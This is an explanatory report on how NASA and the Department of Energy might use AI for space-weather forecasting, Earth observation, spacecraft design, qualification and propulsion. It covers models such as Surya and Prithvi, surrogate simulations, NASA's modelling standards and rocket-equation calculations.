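Agents would also make the false-alarm problem worse if they tested ideas without keeping count. Suppose an agent looks for 10,000 patterns, none of which exist, and accepts any result that would come up by chance only 1% of the time. It will report about 100 false discoveries. A scientist who sees only the most striking one won't know about the other 9,999 attempts, which is another reason to have the agent record its steps.

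Astronomers already have a good way to test such a system. They can add artificial planets to real brightness records, run the whole search and count how many the system finds. They can also scramble the order of the measurements, which destroys any real repeating dips, and count how many planets the system still reports.

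## Predicting space weather and interpreting Earth observations

Besides using AI to search old records, NASA and the Department of Energy (DOE) want to use it to improve space weather prediction and Earth observation, two of the fields on DOE's list. NASA has been building models for both with IBM, and they released their first in 2023, two years before the Genesis Mission began. The models' scores give some idea of what results to expect from the programme.

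### What space weather is and whom it harms

The Sun constantly sends out particles, magnetic fields and radiation. Space weather is how these vary near Earth and how they affect technology and living things. Solar activity rises and falls in a cycle of about 11 years. Near the peak, tangled magnetic fields on the Sun more often release energy suddenly, producing a flash of radiation (a solar flare), a huge cloud of magnetised gas (a coronal mass ejection), or both.

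*Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (Upendran and Ferdousi, 2026) lists disturbed radio links, extra drag on satellites, damaged spacecraft electronics and worse navigation among the effects of space weather. A strong storm can also drive electric currents through power lines and other long conductors on the ground, and cause blackouts. Astronauts face the greatest danger from radiation, but passengers on flights near the poles are also exposed to some of it.

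Warning times vary widely. A flare's X-rays reach Earth in about eight minutes, at the same time as the first image of the flare, so only a forecast made before the flare can give any warning. The solar wind, the steady stream of particles from the Sun, typically takes about four days. Spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun, measure the wind directly but give only tens of minutes' warning.

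Users also need different forecasts, each more specific than a warning that a storm will arrive tomorrow. A power company needs to know about electric fields in the ground, while a satellite operator needs to know the radiation dose.

### How a foundation model learns from unlabelled images

Scientists have far more images of the Sun and Earth than they can label. Developers can begin training a foundation model without labels by having it predict one part of the data from another.

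One method is to hide patches of an image and train the model to fill them in:

loss = (1/M) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the true value of a hidden pixel, x̂ᵢ is the model's guess, and M is the number of hidden pixels. The loss is the average squared error over the hidden pixels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss.

The other method is to predict the future. Roy, Schmude and colleagues (2025), in *Surya*, used it for NASA and IBM's model of the Sun:

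loss = (1/N) × ‖Xₜ₊₁ − f(Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁)‖²

The model f takes the current image of the Sun, Xₜ, and one from an hour earlier, Xₜ₋₁, and predicts the image an hour ahead. The loss is again the average squared error, this time over all N values in the real image Xₜ₊₁. To predict further ahead, the developers replace a real input image with the model's prediction and run the model again. They also trained it this way so that it would learn to handle errors in its own predictions.

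The next step is to adapt the model to a task, such as forecasting flares, for which labelled examples do exist. Retraining every parameter on a small set of examples is expensive, and the model may simply memorise them. Roy and colleagues therefore used a method called low-rank adaptation:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀, one of the model's original tables of parameters, stays fixed. The developers train only two narrow tables, A and B, whose product is a correction to W₀. The rank r is the shorter dimension of A and B, and α sets the strength of the correction. A table of 1,280 by 1,280 has about 1.6 million entries, but with a rank of 8, A and B have about 20,000 between them.

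### Surya, a model of the Sun

Surya has 366 million parameters. Its data come from the Solar Dynamics Observatory, a NASA spacecraft that has observed the Sun since 2010. Each observation has 13 layers. Eight show ultraviolet light from the Sun's atmosphere, and five show the magnetic field and the motion of the surface. Each layer is 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, and the dataset has one observation every 12 minutes. It takes up 257 terabytes, about 0.2% of NASA's science archive.

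The team first tested much simpler ways to predict the next hour's image. Assuming that nothing would change gave an error of 0.594 in the model's units. A network with only 642 parameters, which could learn only how the Sun's rotation shifts the picture, reduced the error to 0.338. A model can therefore do fairly well at this task by learning that the Sun turns, so the results on other tasks matter more.

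| Task | Measure | Surya | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining magnetically active regions | Overlap with the correct outline (higher is better) | 0.768 | 0.688 |
| Forecasting strong flares in the next 24 hours | True skill statistic (higher is better) | 0.436 | 0.358 |
| Forecasting solar wind speed four days ahead | Typical error in km/s (lower is better) | 75.9 | 93.8 |
| Estimating the Sun's extreme ultraviolet spectrum | Average error in % (lower is better) | 1.48 | 1.68 |

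Surya scored best in all four comparisons, but some of the other models were weak. In the flare comparison, one of the two standard networks scored 0.018, hardly better than guessing. The solar wind result looks less impressive beside specialised methods. Using the wind speed from 27 days earlier, when the same side of the Sun faced Earth, as the forecast gives a typical error of 89 km/s. Models that also use recent measurements of the wind have reduced the error to between 61 and 71 km/s. Roy and colleagues call that comparison unfair because Surya had only images, but a forecaster would have the measurements, so it seems reasonable for practical purposes. The models also cover different dates.

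The ultraviolet result is more encouraging. Surya's average error is about the same as that of the model forecasters already use (1.5%), but that model needs data from several instruments on different spacecraft.

Surya can also predict images of a flare without further training. For a flare in January 2015, the predicted brightness closely followed the real brightness in all but one of the ultraviolet layers. The team showed only a few selected flares, so it is unclear how often the model would predict a flare that never happened.

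The initial training used 128 Nvidia A100 chips. When the team later trained Surya to predict several hours ahead, slow data loading left the chips idle and limited the work more than the model's size did. DOE's far larger computers would have the same problem unless data could be loaded faster.

### How to judge a flare forecast

The true skill statistic (TSS) is the share of real events that a forecast catches minus the share of quiet periods it wrongly flags:

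TSS = caught events ÷ all events − false alarms ÷ all quiet periods

A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Always predicting a flare also scores about 0, because it catches every flare but gives a false alarm for every quiet period.

Bauer, Asensio Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, independently tested Surya after adapting it to forecast flares of class M or X, the two strongest classes. They used observations from January 2020 to April 2023, which Surya's original training had not included. Surya predicted 57% of the flaring periods and wrongly flagged about 10% of the quiet ones. Its TSS, calculated from the unrounded rates, was 0.48, and three other models scored higher.

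| Model | Flaring periods caught | Quiet periods wrongly flagged | TSS | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-CNN, which examines the Sun tile by tile | 82% | 24% | 0.58 | 39% |
| Standard network with small images of the whole Sun | 81% | 29% | 0.52 | 34% |
| ARENA, which examines only active regions | 87% | 36% | 0.51 | 31% |
| Adapted Surya | 57% | 10% | 0.48 | 54% |

Surya has the lowest TSS but the highest share of correct warnings. These rates imply that a strong flare followed about 160 of every 1,000 observations. Surya would catch about 91 of those 160 and raise 84 false alarms, while ARENA would catch 139 and raise about 302. A team planning a spacewalk might prefer ARENA, while a satellite operator who has to shut down instruments after every warning would probably prefer Surya.

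The ranking also depends on the threshold for issuing a warning, which Bauer and colleagues set at a model output of 0.5. With a lower threshold, Surya would catch more flares and raise more false alarms, and its TSS might improve. The researchers also warn that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because they took P-CNN's scores from another paper, and the other three entries combine several trained versions of a model, while Surya had only one.

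Even so, the standard network came close to Surya, and did better on some measures, using images only 224 pixels wide and a design about 20 times smaller. The benefit of training a foundation model for flares is therefore still uncertain.

When events are rare, a model can also have a high TSS despite raising many false alarms. In a small test on data from 2017, a model that judged active regions one at a time had a TSS of 0.85, but only 10% of its warnings were right. *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026) makes the same point and calls TSS potentially misleading when used alone.

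Some false alarms were nearly correct, however. In July 2017, ARENA kept its warning up for days around two flares from the same active region. The region was probably dangerous throughout, but the test counted any warning more than 24 hours before a flare as wrong.

### Why extreme storms are the hardest to predict

Models have the fewest training examples for the storms that matter most. When Bauer and colleagues trained their network on data with flares at their natural frequency, it predicted "no flare" almost every time. They had to discard many of the quiet observations to get useful warnings. According to *On the optimal prediction of extreme events*, the best forecasts of M-class flares have a claimed true skill statistic (TSS) of 0.7 or more, while forecasts of the stronger X-class flares barely reach 0.5 in real operation.

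Surya's training images span 2010 to 2019, less than one full solar cycle. They don't include the 1989 storm that blacked out Quebec or the severe storm of May 2024. The scores above don't show how Surya would handle a storm much larger than any in its training data.

Training a model to minimise squared error makes this worse. Suppose a patch of the Sun has a 10% chance of reaching a brightness of 100 and otherwise stays at 0. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 10, a brightness that never occurs. Models trained this way tend to blur sharp features, as Surya does. Roy and colleagues tried a method that allows for several possible outcomes, which gave finer detail but also occasional false patches in the image.

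Forecasts of solar activity can also be wrong by more than their stated uncertainty. *SHAPE* (2026) describes a forecast of the number of flares each year, trained on data up to the end of 2020. It reproduced the rise in activity after 2020 well, but the count for 2024 was above the model's 99.73% range, which should miss only about one year in 370. The Sun had produced more active regions than usual, and more complex ones, which a model based only on past flare counts couldn't account for.

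Measurement errors can also make storms look less dangerous than they are. Physicists proposed more than ten theories to explain why Earth's magnetic surroundings seemed to respond less and less as the solar wind grew stronger. Upendran and Ferdousi describe a recent study that traced the effect to the instruments' position. During storms, the wind measured upstream differs by at least 30% from the wind that reaches Earth. The highest readings are often too high, so Earth's response looks too weak. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the effects of extreme storms could be up to twice as large as earlier estimates. An AI model trained on the uncorrected data would probably learn to underestimate the worst storms.

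Physical simulations can supply examples of events missing from the historical record, and DOE has expertise in simulation. Upendran and Ferdousi describe a surrogate model that estimates the state of the Sun's outer atmosphere about 1,800 times faster than the simulation it imitates. But a surrogate has the same simplifications as its simulation, such as assumptions about how the gas heats up. A more modest approach keeps a known equation for how the solar wind slows a coronal mass ejection and uses AI only to find the equation's coefficients. This approach has given arrival times even for two ejections that meet on the way to Earth.

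### The Prithvi models for Earth and weather

NASA and IBM's main family of foundation models is called Prithvi, Sanskrit for "Earth". The first model, from 2023, had 100 million parameters. *Prithvi-EO-2.0* (Szwarcman et al., 2024) introduced its successor, which comes in versions with 300 million and 600 million parameters.

The developers trained Prithvi-EO-2.0 by hiding parts of 4.2 million image samples from around the world. The images come from the American Landsat and European Sentinel-2 satellites and have a resolution of 30 metres. Some versions also receive the date and location of each image, which helps because a brown field means different things in January and July.

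Users have adapted the models to map floods, burned land and landslides. NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026) describes a group that used Prithvi to predict where locusts would breed in Africa, a use its developers had not thought of. According to NASA, Australian researchers have run the model on two platforms in orbit, one of them aboard the International Space Station. A satellite running the model could map a flood itself and send down the map before the much larger images.

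Prithvi-EO 2.0 did 8% better than the first version on GEO-Bench, a set of standard tests, according to Maginative's *IBM and NASA Unveil Prithvi-EO 2.0*. That comparison doesn't show whether either version beats a simpler model. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which a simple network outperformed Prithvi at detecting buildings. The benchmark probably tested the first version, since the second came out only in December 2024.

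Flood mapping has had more detailed testing. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026), by a group that includes Prithvi's developers, reports that the model's largest version scored 83.1% for water in its original test. This score is the area that both the model and the correct map mark as water, divided by the area that either marks. A measure that counts all pixels together gave 97.7%, but dry land makes up most of a typical image and is easier to get right. When the group ran the model on other floods around the world without retraining, it found most of the water but also marked a good deal of dry land as flooded. Rescue teams may prefer this error to missing flooded land, but an insurer would not.

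In an earlier study, the version with 600 million parameters missed less water than the one with 300 million but raised more false alarms. Speed also matters if NASA wants to process a large archive. In *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a comparison of many such models, the 300-million-parameter version processed 139 images a second, less than half as many as the first Prithvi.

IBM announced Prithvi WxC, a foundation model for weather and climate, in September 2024. Its training combined filling in hidden data with forecasting. Tech Monitor reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory contributed to it. NASA had therefore already worked with a DOE laboratory on a foundation model.

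The newest model in the family, which IBM (2026) and NASA released on September 10, is for the Moon. According to The Next Web's *IBM and NASA release an open-source lunar foundation model*, one of its uses is mapping craters, which helps NASA choose landing sites. The makers of these models have not said that any of them came out of the Genesis Mission's challenges. NASA credits Prithvi to its own "5+1 AI for Science" strategy.

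### What happens when instruments age or change

Cameras in space slowly lose sensitivity, which could make the Sun appear to dim in the data a model uses. Roy and colleagues adjusted the brightness of Surya's images to correct for this. They also made the Sun the same size in each image, because it looks slightly larger when Earth is closer to it. The adjustments work only as long as someone keeps the calibration up to date.

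A new instrument is a bigger problem because Surya requires the same 13 layers as input from a spacecraft launched in 2010, and a replacement may observe at other wavelengths or in less detail. Other solar telescopes are operating at the same time, so researchers can compare their images with the spacecraft's while it still works, and use the comparisons to adapt the model in advance.

*Cross-Modal Solar Image Synthesis* (2026) adapted Surya to turn infrared images of helium on the Sun into the ultraviolet images the model normally uses. The study did not compare Surya with an untrained or smaller network, so its results cannot show how much Surya's earlier training helped.

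Prithvi has a similar limit. *Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026) notes that the original design accepts only the six colour bands it was trained on. Prithvi cannot use radar images, which can show a flood through cloud, without changes to the model. TerraMind, a later model by IBM, NASA and the European Space Agency, combines several types of data.

NASA avoided part of the problem for Prithvi by making the Landsat and Sentinel-2 images comparable before training. Those satellites take fairly similar pictures of Earth. Combining images of the Sun with particle counts and magnetic readings from Earth would be much harder.

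### What hurricane forecasts show about daily use

Hurricane forecasting is better evidence of how AI prediction works in daily use. The leading model comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and is not part of NASA's challenge. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP news story, reports that DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The extra day gives cities more time to evacuate. The centre counts the model among its best tools, but its forecasters still make the official forecast.

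*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes DeepMind's successful forecast of Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida, in October 2026. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, but by the end of the 2025 season it was already among the best at predicting both path and strength.

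Space weather forecasters can't expect the same progress as hurricane forecasters just by using similar AI. A hurricane is visible for days, and instruments around the world measure the air that steers it, whereas a flare can start within minutes and physicists still don't know exactly what triggers one. Hurricane forecasters could also run the new model beside conventional ones and check it against every storm. Surya has had no comparable trial, and its developers describe their flare forecasts as a proof of concept that isn't ready for operational use.

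## Designing, testing and qualifying space systems faster

NASA hopes to use AI to speed up qualification, the tests and analysis that show a part or system is fit to fly. Engineers building a lunar habitat rely on qualification because they can't test the habitat over many seasons, as forecasters can with a hurricane model, before people live in it.

NASA's engineering challenge shares its title, "Ensuring American Space Superiority", with an executive order that Trump issued in December 2025. Isaacman told a Senate subcommittee that the order directs NASA to land Americans on the Moon by 2028 (Isaacman, 2026, *Statement of Jared Isaacman*). In October, NASA and its partners were still preparing crew landers for 2028 (Beckinger, 2026, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*).

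### The Moon base as one connected system

NASA announced the Moon base on March 24, 2026, and plans to build it near the lunar south pole in three phases. The dates below come from NASA's *Moon Base* (2026), a web page updated on November 8. The other figures come from NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026), published in April, so they may have changed since.

| Phase | Dates | Main aim | Launches | Landings | Cargo (tonnes) |
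|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Now to 2029 | Land reliably and test equipment | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Two | 2029 to 2032 | Set up the first power, transport and communications systems | 27 | 24 | 60 |
| Three | 2032 onwards | Assemble a permanent outpost | 29 | 28 | 150 |

The average landing would deliver about 190 kilograms in phase one and more than five tonnes in phase three. At the March event, NASA estimated that the first two phases would cost $10 billion each and the third at least as much, according to The Space Review's *Igniting a new vision for NASA* (2026).

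On November 7 NASA chose eight companies to compete for lunar cargo deliveries. *NASA unveils $10B Moon base contract as SpaceX, Blue Origin join lunar* (Baehr, 2026) describes the arrangement as a $10 billion contract framework. *NASA selects 8 companies for new lunar cargo delivery program* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that NASA also plans to buy parts for a small tower that combines communications with solar arrays, batteries and wireless power transfer.

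Even a small tower affects the equipment around it. The Sun stays near the horizon at the south pole, so every new structure casts a long shadow that can reduce the power from nearby solar panels. Engineers could move the tower away from the habitat, but then they would need a longer cable or a stronger wireless link. Landing sites involve a similar trade-off. A lander's exhaust throws dust and stones at anything nearby, but if the site is farther away, the rovers have to drive farther and use more of the base's power to recharge.

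A small change can also use up a lot of cargo space. In phase one NASA wants to demonstrate a power system of 5 kilowatts and equipment that survives at least 120 hours of darkness. Suppose a habitat's heaters turn out to need 1 kilowatt more than planned:

extra energy = 1 kilowatt × 120 hours = 120 kilowatt-hours

If the batteries store 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the base needs another 600 kilograms of them, which is 30% of the two tonnes that NASA wants a single cargo lander to carry in phase one. Charging the extra batteries takes more solar panels, which cast more shade.

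NASA has limited this problem at first by designing early equipment, including the initial habitat, to be self-sufficient. Later it wants the base's systems to share power, communications, navigation and logistics. Sharing would make the base more efficient and flexible, but a fault or late change in one system could affect more of the others. Many companies and countries will build the parts, so NASA also wants common standards for power connections, docking and communications. A good standard might save as much time as AI, because a rover team can ignore most changes to the power station as long as the plug stays the same.

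NASA has reason to look for faster methods. Isaacman told the senators that government auditors had found about $15 billion in cost overruns on major NASA projects since 2009. One contract, for a mobile launch platform, began at $383 million with delivery due in March 2023. Its projected cost had risen to $1.8 billion, with years of work left.

But Isaacman mostly blamed rockets that fly too rarely and change too much between flights, and needless bureaucracy, rather than slow engineering calculations. NASA has also found ways to save time without AI. In March it asked three companies to replace their proposed Moon rovers with smaller, simpler ones that could be ready sooner.

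### From requirements to operation

AI could help at every step of a project, but each step also includes work that it can't replace.

| Step | What AI could do | What still needs people or physical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Turn written needs into numerical limits and look for conflicts | Engineers decide what the system must survive and how much risk to accept |
| Design | Propose many shapes or layouts that meet the limits | Engineers look for missing requirements and parts that nobody can make |
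| Simulation | Screen thousands of designs with a surrogate model | Engineers run full simulations of the best designs and compare them with measurements |
| Testing | Suggest the most informative tests and flag odd readings | Technicians shake, load, heat and cool real hardware |
| Qualification | Collect the evidence for each requirement and find gaps | Responsible officials judge the evidence and accept the remaining risk |
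| Operation | Detect faults early and suggest responses | Crews and controllers approve dangerous actions, and engineers investigate surprises |

A missing requirement is especially hard for AI to catch, because design software works only towards the goals it is given. If nobody specifies that an astronaut in thick gloves must be able to open a hatch, the software may produce a latch that is light and strong but too small to grip.

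AI may be most useful for tracing the effects of a design change. If heaters need an extra kilowatt, agentic AI could use models of the batteries, landers and solar panels to find the resulting conflicts in an afternoon, while separate teams might take weeks. But easier redesign could encourage more changes, and each change to flight hardware can force engineers to repeat tests. This could delay the flight even if the design work is faster.

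### Structural parts designed by AI

*Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) compares human and AI designs for a bracket on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, wanted a bracket of about 200 grams that could hold a 1.35-kilogram assembly through the jolt of a parachute opening. It also had to be stiff enough not to vibrate at frequencies below 100 hertz, because the telescope's cooler might set off such vibrations.

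Two expert engineers spent two days on the problem and produced four versions. The first was too heavy, and the fourth met the requirements but was impractical to make. For the AI version, one engineer spent about 30 minutes entering the requirements, and commercial design software then ran for about an hour.

The AI designs also performed better. McClelland measured stiffness by the lowest frequency at which a bracket naturally vibrates, divided by its mass. The third human version scored 240 hertz per kilogram, compared with 740 for a machined AI design and 885 for a 3D-printed one. The highest stress was about seven times lower in the machined design and nine times lower in the printed one.

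This software is quite different from the foundation models NASA uses on images. It relies heavily on topology optimisation, which calculates the stress in a block of material, removes material that carries little load and repeats the process. McClelland describes no training on earlier designs and calls the algorithms "known and predictable". That makes the method easier to trust than a neural network, but it also makes the bracket only weak evidence of what newer kinds of AI can do.

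In vibration tests of three brackets, the measured frequencies were within 3% of the predictions. The strength predictions were much less accurate. The brackets generally withstood loads more than 200% above the predicted limit, which is an error on the safe side. The analysis also predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the machined one, but they were weaker.

For automated design, the wrong ranking is the more worrying mistake because it leads the software to pick a weaker part. The software would still pick the strongest part if every estimate were too low by the same factor. McClelland suggests that the data on the printed metals were less accurate, because the metals' strength can depend on the printing process and the figures came from manufacturers' data sheets.

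NASA also requires extra testing and inspection of printed parts before they fly, which adds time and cost. Goddard engineers avoided most of this by machining their AI designs from familiar metals. Of the other parts the paper describes, only one large titanium mount gained a critical advantage from printing.

According to Nextgov's *NASA Uses AI to Design Mission Hardware* (2023), the software can produce a design in an hour or two, but the whole process up to a finished part takes about a week. If a person spent two days on the design instead, the process would take about nine days.

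McClelland also claims that the method reduces development from months to days. Much of this gain probably comes from fewer handovers. At Goddard, separate groups or companies often design, analyse and make a part, sending it back and forth. The software lets one engineer do most of the design and analysis. NASA might get some of this benefit by putting its specialists in one room, as the two-day bracket exercise suggests.

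People still check the results. McClelland told Nextgov that "the algorithms do need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin. Engineers also analyse each part with NASA's standard validation software, a useful safeguard because its checks do not depend on the design program.

By 2022 Goddard had applied the method to 20 other parts, the largest about 0.6 metres across. In *Evolved Structures*, McClelland (2024) said NASA planned to use such parts on Dragonfly, a nuclear-powered drone bound for Saturn's moon Titan, and on Mars Sample Return. NASA has since cancelled Mars Sample Return and intends to launch Dragonfly in 2028.

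The goals for AI design have grown much faster than the complexity of the parts designed so far. *Text-to-Spaceship* (McClelland, 2026) describes a system in which engineers state requirements in ordinary language and AI tools handle design, analysis and manufacturing, making mission development about ten times faster. *NASA Tests AI's Ability To Engineer A Spaceship* (Reim) reports that a small NASA group is testing whether teams of AI agents can develop a spacecraft from a couple of sentences. The bracket had six requirements, all easy to measure, while a spacecraft has far more, many of which conflict.

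### How a surrogate model saves time, and how it fails

Engineers often have many more possible designs than they can afford to simulate. Suppose they have 100,000 designs for a part, and each simulation takes 10 hours:

simulating everything = 100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 computer-hours

With a surrogate model, they simulate 1,000 designs, train the surrogate on the results and use it to estimate the other 99,000. They then run the full simulation on the 50 that look best:

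using a surrogate = (1,000 × 10) + (50 × 10) = 10,500 computer-hours

Training and screening add a small cost. The engineers use about 95 times less computing, and the full simulation still checks every finalist.

This works well if the 1,000 training designs are similar to the rest. Imagine that the part is a hollow strut between 2 and 10 centimetres wide, always made with the same amount of metal. A wider strut is harder to bend, but its wall is thinner, and at some point the wall crumples first. In this invented case, the strut's strength in kilonewtons is:

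strength = the smaller of width² and 625 ÷ width²

The engineers usually build slim struts, so they train the surrogate only on widths from 2 to 4 centimetres, where the wall never crumples. The surrogate learns that strength grows with the square of the width and applies the same rule to wider struts.

| Width (cm) | Surrogate's estimate (kilonewtons) | Full simulation (kilonewtons) |
|---|---|---|
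| 4 (widest in training) | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 36 | 17 |
| 8 | 64 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 6 |

The 50 designs with the highest estimates are all close to 10 centimetres wide. The engineers reject them because the full simulation shows they are weak. The best strut, 5 centimetres wide, isn't among the 50, so the engineers may settle for the 4-centimetre strut, which carries about a third less load. Re-simulating the finalists keeps the engineers from choosing a weak design, but it doesn't help them find a good one that the surrogate ranked too low.

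They can often fix this by adding the 50 failures to the training data, retraining the surrogate and screening again. Ten rounds would take about 15,000 computer-hours, still a small fraction of a million. They could also include a few extreme designs in the first 1,000, or have the software warn them when a candidate lies outside the training range.

None of these remedies would work if the full simulation also left out crumpling. Only a test on a real strut would then reveal the mistake.

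### Simulating a crewed landing on Mars

NASA has already used DOE supercomputers to study how to land astronauts on Mars, which it can't fully test on Earth. Its robotic Mars landers have weighed about a tonne, but one for astronauts would weigh 20 to 50 times more. The Martian atmosphere is too thin for parachutes to slow such a heavy craft. The leading alternative is retropropulsion, in which the lander fires its engines in the direction of travel.

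Since 2019 a NASA-led team has simulated this at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), part of DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The team first used the Summit supercomputer to calculate the airflow around the lander at fixed speeds, from 2.5 down to 0.8 times the speed of sound. OLCF's *NASA team releases Mars landing simulation data to encourage new research* (2020) reports that NASA published nearly 400 terabytes of results on six flight scenarios so that others could develop better modelling tools.

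In 2021 the team added the chemistry of the engine exhaust mixing with the Martian atmosphere. Each simulation used 15,000 to 20,000 graphics chips and produced a petabyte of data. The results differed in important ways from those of the earlier, simpler gas model.

The team then connected the airflow simulation to NASA's flight software so that the lander could steer. Export rules were stricter for the flight software, so the team ran it at a NASA facility while it exchanged data in real time with the supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Setting up the connection took about a year of planning and coordination, and a faster AI model would not have shortened most of that work.

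In late 2023 the team used Frontier for two weeks to simulate 35 seconds of controlled descent from an altitude of 8 kilometres to about 1 kilometre. The lander steered with its eight main engines and used smaller thrusters to control its roll. OLCF calls the flight "autonomous" because software controlled the lander. OLCF's account describes conventional physics simulation and flight control, and does not mention AI.

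These simulations are good evidence that NASA and DOE can work together on a difficult engineering problem, but they don't show that AI can speed it up. A surrogate would be useful because mission planners want to try many speeds, angles and engine settings. But if each simulation used to train it took two weeks on Frontier, 1,000 simulations would take 38 years. The team would probably have to train the surrogate mainly on faster, less accurate simulations and correct it with a few detailed ones.

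Project leader Eric Nielsen told OLCF that NASA also has no data to validate the results. Wind tunnels can reproduce only part of the physics, and NASA's measurements from robotic landings don't cover such a large craft using its engines to slow down.

### Whether AI can preserve mission assurance

The Department of Energy's promise of faster development with no loss of safety or performance also covers "mission assurance", the work of making sure a mission does what it should. NASA can already judge part of this promise with its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). The standard has 43 requirements and grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had estimated the damage to its heat shield with a model based on much smaller debris.

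Under the standard, engineers first consider how serious a wrong decision would be and how much the model influences the decision. They then assess the model on five factors, including the quality of its data and how well it matches reality. They assess each particular use of the model on six more factors, including the uncertainty of the results and whether small changes in the inputs would alter them.

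According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software company Validas, the scores run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A model scores 4 for validation only if all its outputs agree well with data from the real system across that system's full operation.

Engineers shook real brackets and measured nearly the predicted frequencies, which is good evidence for the bracket's stiffness. The evidence for its strength is weaker. The Mars simulation can't score 4 for validation until such a lander has flown, however detailed the calculation becomes. A surrogate trained on that simulation would have the same limitation and add its own errors. For instance, if a surrogate is within 5% of a simulation and the simulation is within 3% of a real measurement, the surrogate could be wrong by about 8%.

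Speeding up development without reducing safety is easiest when AI only proposes designs. If the software suggests a poor bracket, the usual analysis and tests should catch it, and NASA loses a little time. However, this use of AI saves time only in the early steps.

Qualification could go much faster only if NASA accepted AI predictions in place of some physical tests, and those predictions would have to meet a high standard. An older edition of NASA's software rules required project managers to use "validated and accredited" models and simulations when qualifying flight software or equipment. Validating an AI surrogate requires measurements of real hardware, and collecting them could use up some of the time the surrogate was meant to save. Surrogates would save the most time on parts that NASA builds many times, such as standard connectors or battery units for the base. They would save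 less on a one-off habitat, which would provide much less data.

In February NASA (2026) approved a new edition of the standard's handbook, which adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models. The AI section takes up about two of the handbook's 175 pages, so engineers will have to work out many details for themselves.

The standard lets each project choose its own acceptance criteria rather than setting a single pass mark. A designated NASA authority must approve those criteria and any changes the project wants to make to the requirements. If AI tools produce ten times as many designs and analyses, reviewers could become the new bottleneck, and NASA would need more of them or a good way to decide which results they should focus on.

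## Propulsion, space processors and flight calculations

In its official entry for NASA's space systems challenge, the Department of Energy describes propulsion, processors and flight calculations in only a few words each and doesn't say which kind of AI would suit them. The three differ most in how hard it is to check an AI's answer. Engineers can check a proposed flight path on a computer in minutes, but a chip needs months of tests, and a new kind of engine has to fly before anyone can be sure how well it works.

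### The limits of chemical engines

FedScoop reported that Isaacman spoke at the July summit about getting beyond chemical propulsion. In that remark, he did not say which engine he meant or what AI would do for it.

A chemical engine gets its energy by burning its propellant, which limits how fast the exhaust can leave the engine. The rocket equation shows why that matters:

speed change = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

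Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the final mass is what remains once the propellant is gone. Engineers usually describe an engine by its specific impulse, in seconds, which they multiply by 9.81 to get the exhaust speed in metres per second. Rearranging the equation gives the share of the starting mass that must be propellant:

propellant share = 1 − e^(−speed change ÷ exhaust speed)

Take a speed change of 6 kilometres per second and a specific impulse of 450 seconds, which is close to the best a chemical engine can do:

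exhaust speed = 450 × 9.81 ≈ 4,410 metres per second

propellant share = 1 − e^(−6,000 ÷ 4,410) ≈ 74%

| Type of engine | Specific impulse (seconds) | Propellant share | What is left of a 12-tonne spacecraft (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 450 | 74% | 3.1 |
| Nuclear thermal | about 900 | 49% | 6.1 |
| Electric | 3,000 | 18% | 9.8 |

In a nuclear thermal engine, a reactor heats hydrogen, which rushes out through a nozzle. An electric thruster strips electrons from the atoms of a gas such as xenon and uses an electric field to accelerate the charged atoms to tens of kilometres per second. The electricity can come from solar panels or a reactor.

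The last column of the table makes nuclear-electric craft look better than they are, because the 9.8 tonnes would have to include a reactor, its shield and its cooling system as well as the payload.

### Why electric thrusters push so weakly

Faster exhaust saves propellant but takes more energy. For a given power supply, the thrust is:

thrust = 2 × efficiency × power ÷ exhaust speed

With 25 kilowatts of electricity, an efficiency of 60% and a specific impulse of 3,000 seconds:

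thrust = 2 × 0.6 × 25,000 ÷ 29,400 ≈ 1 newton

One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. That much thrust would speed up a 12-tonne spacecraft by about 7 metres per second each day. At that rate, a change of 6 kilometres per second would take about two years, whereas a chemical engine could do it in minutes.

Slow thrusting usually requires a larger speed change too. A spacecraft 400 kilometres above Earth travels at about 7.7 kilometres per second. A short, powerful burn there can free it from Earth's gravity by adding another 3.2 kilometres per second, because a burn adds the most energy when the craft is moving fast. An electric craft has to spread its thrusting over months as it spirals outwards and slows, so it needs a total speed change of about 7.7 kilometres per second to escape.

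The electric craft still uses less propellant, about 23% of its starting mass compared with 51% for the chemical one, but its advantage has shrunk from a factor of four to a little over two. With one newton of thrust, the 12-tonne electric craft would also take about two and a half years to leave Earth.

### SR-1 Freedom

NASA plans to avoid the slow spiral away from Earth with Space Reactor-1 (SR-1) Freedom, its first spacecraft to use a reactor for electric propulsion. NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* lists launching on a path that already escapes Earth as a mission objective, so the spacecraft would escape using the launch rocket instead of electric thrusters, which do this badly. SR-1 is to carry three small helicopters, together called SkyFall, to Mars.

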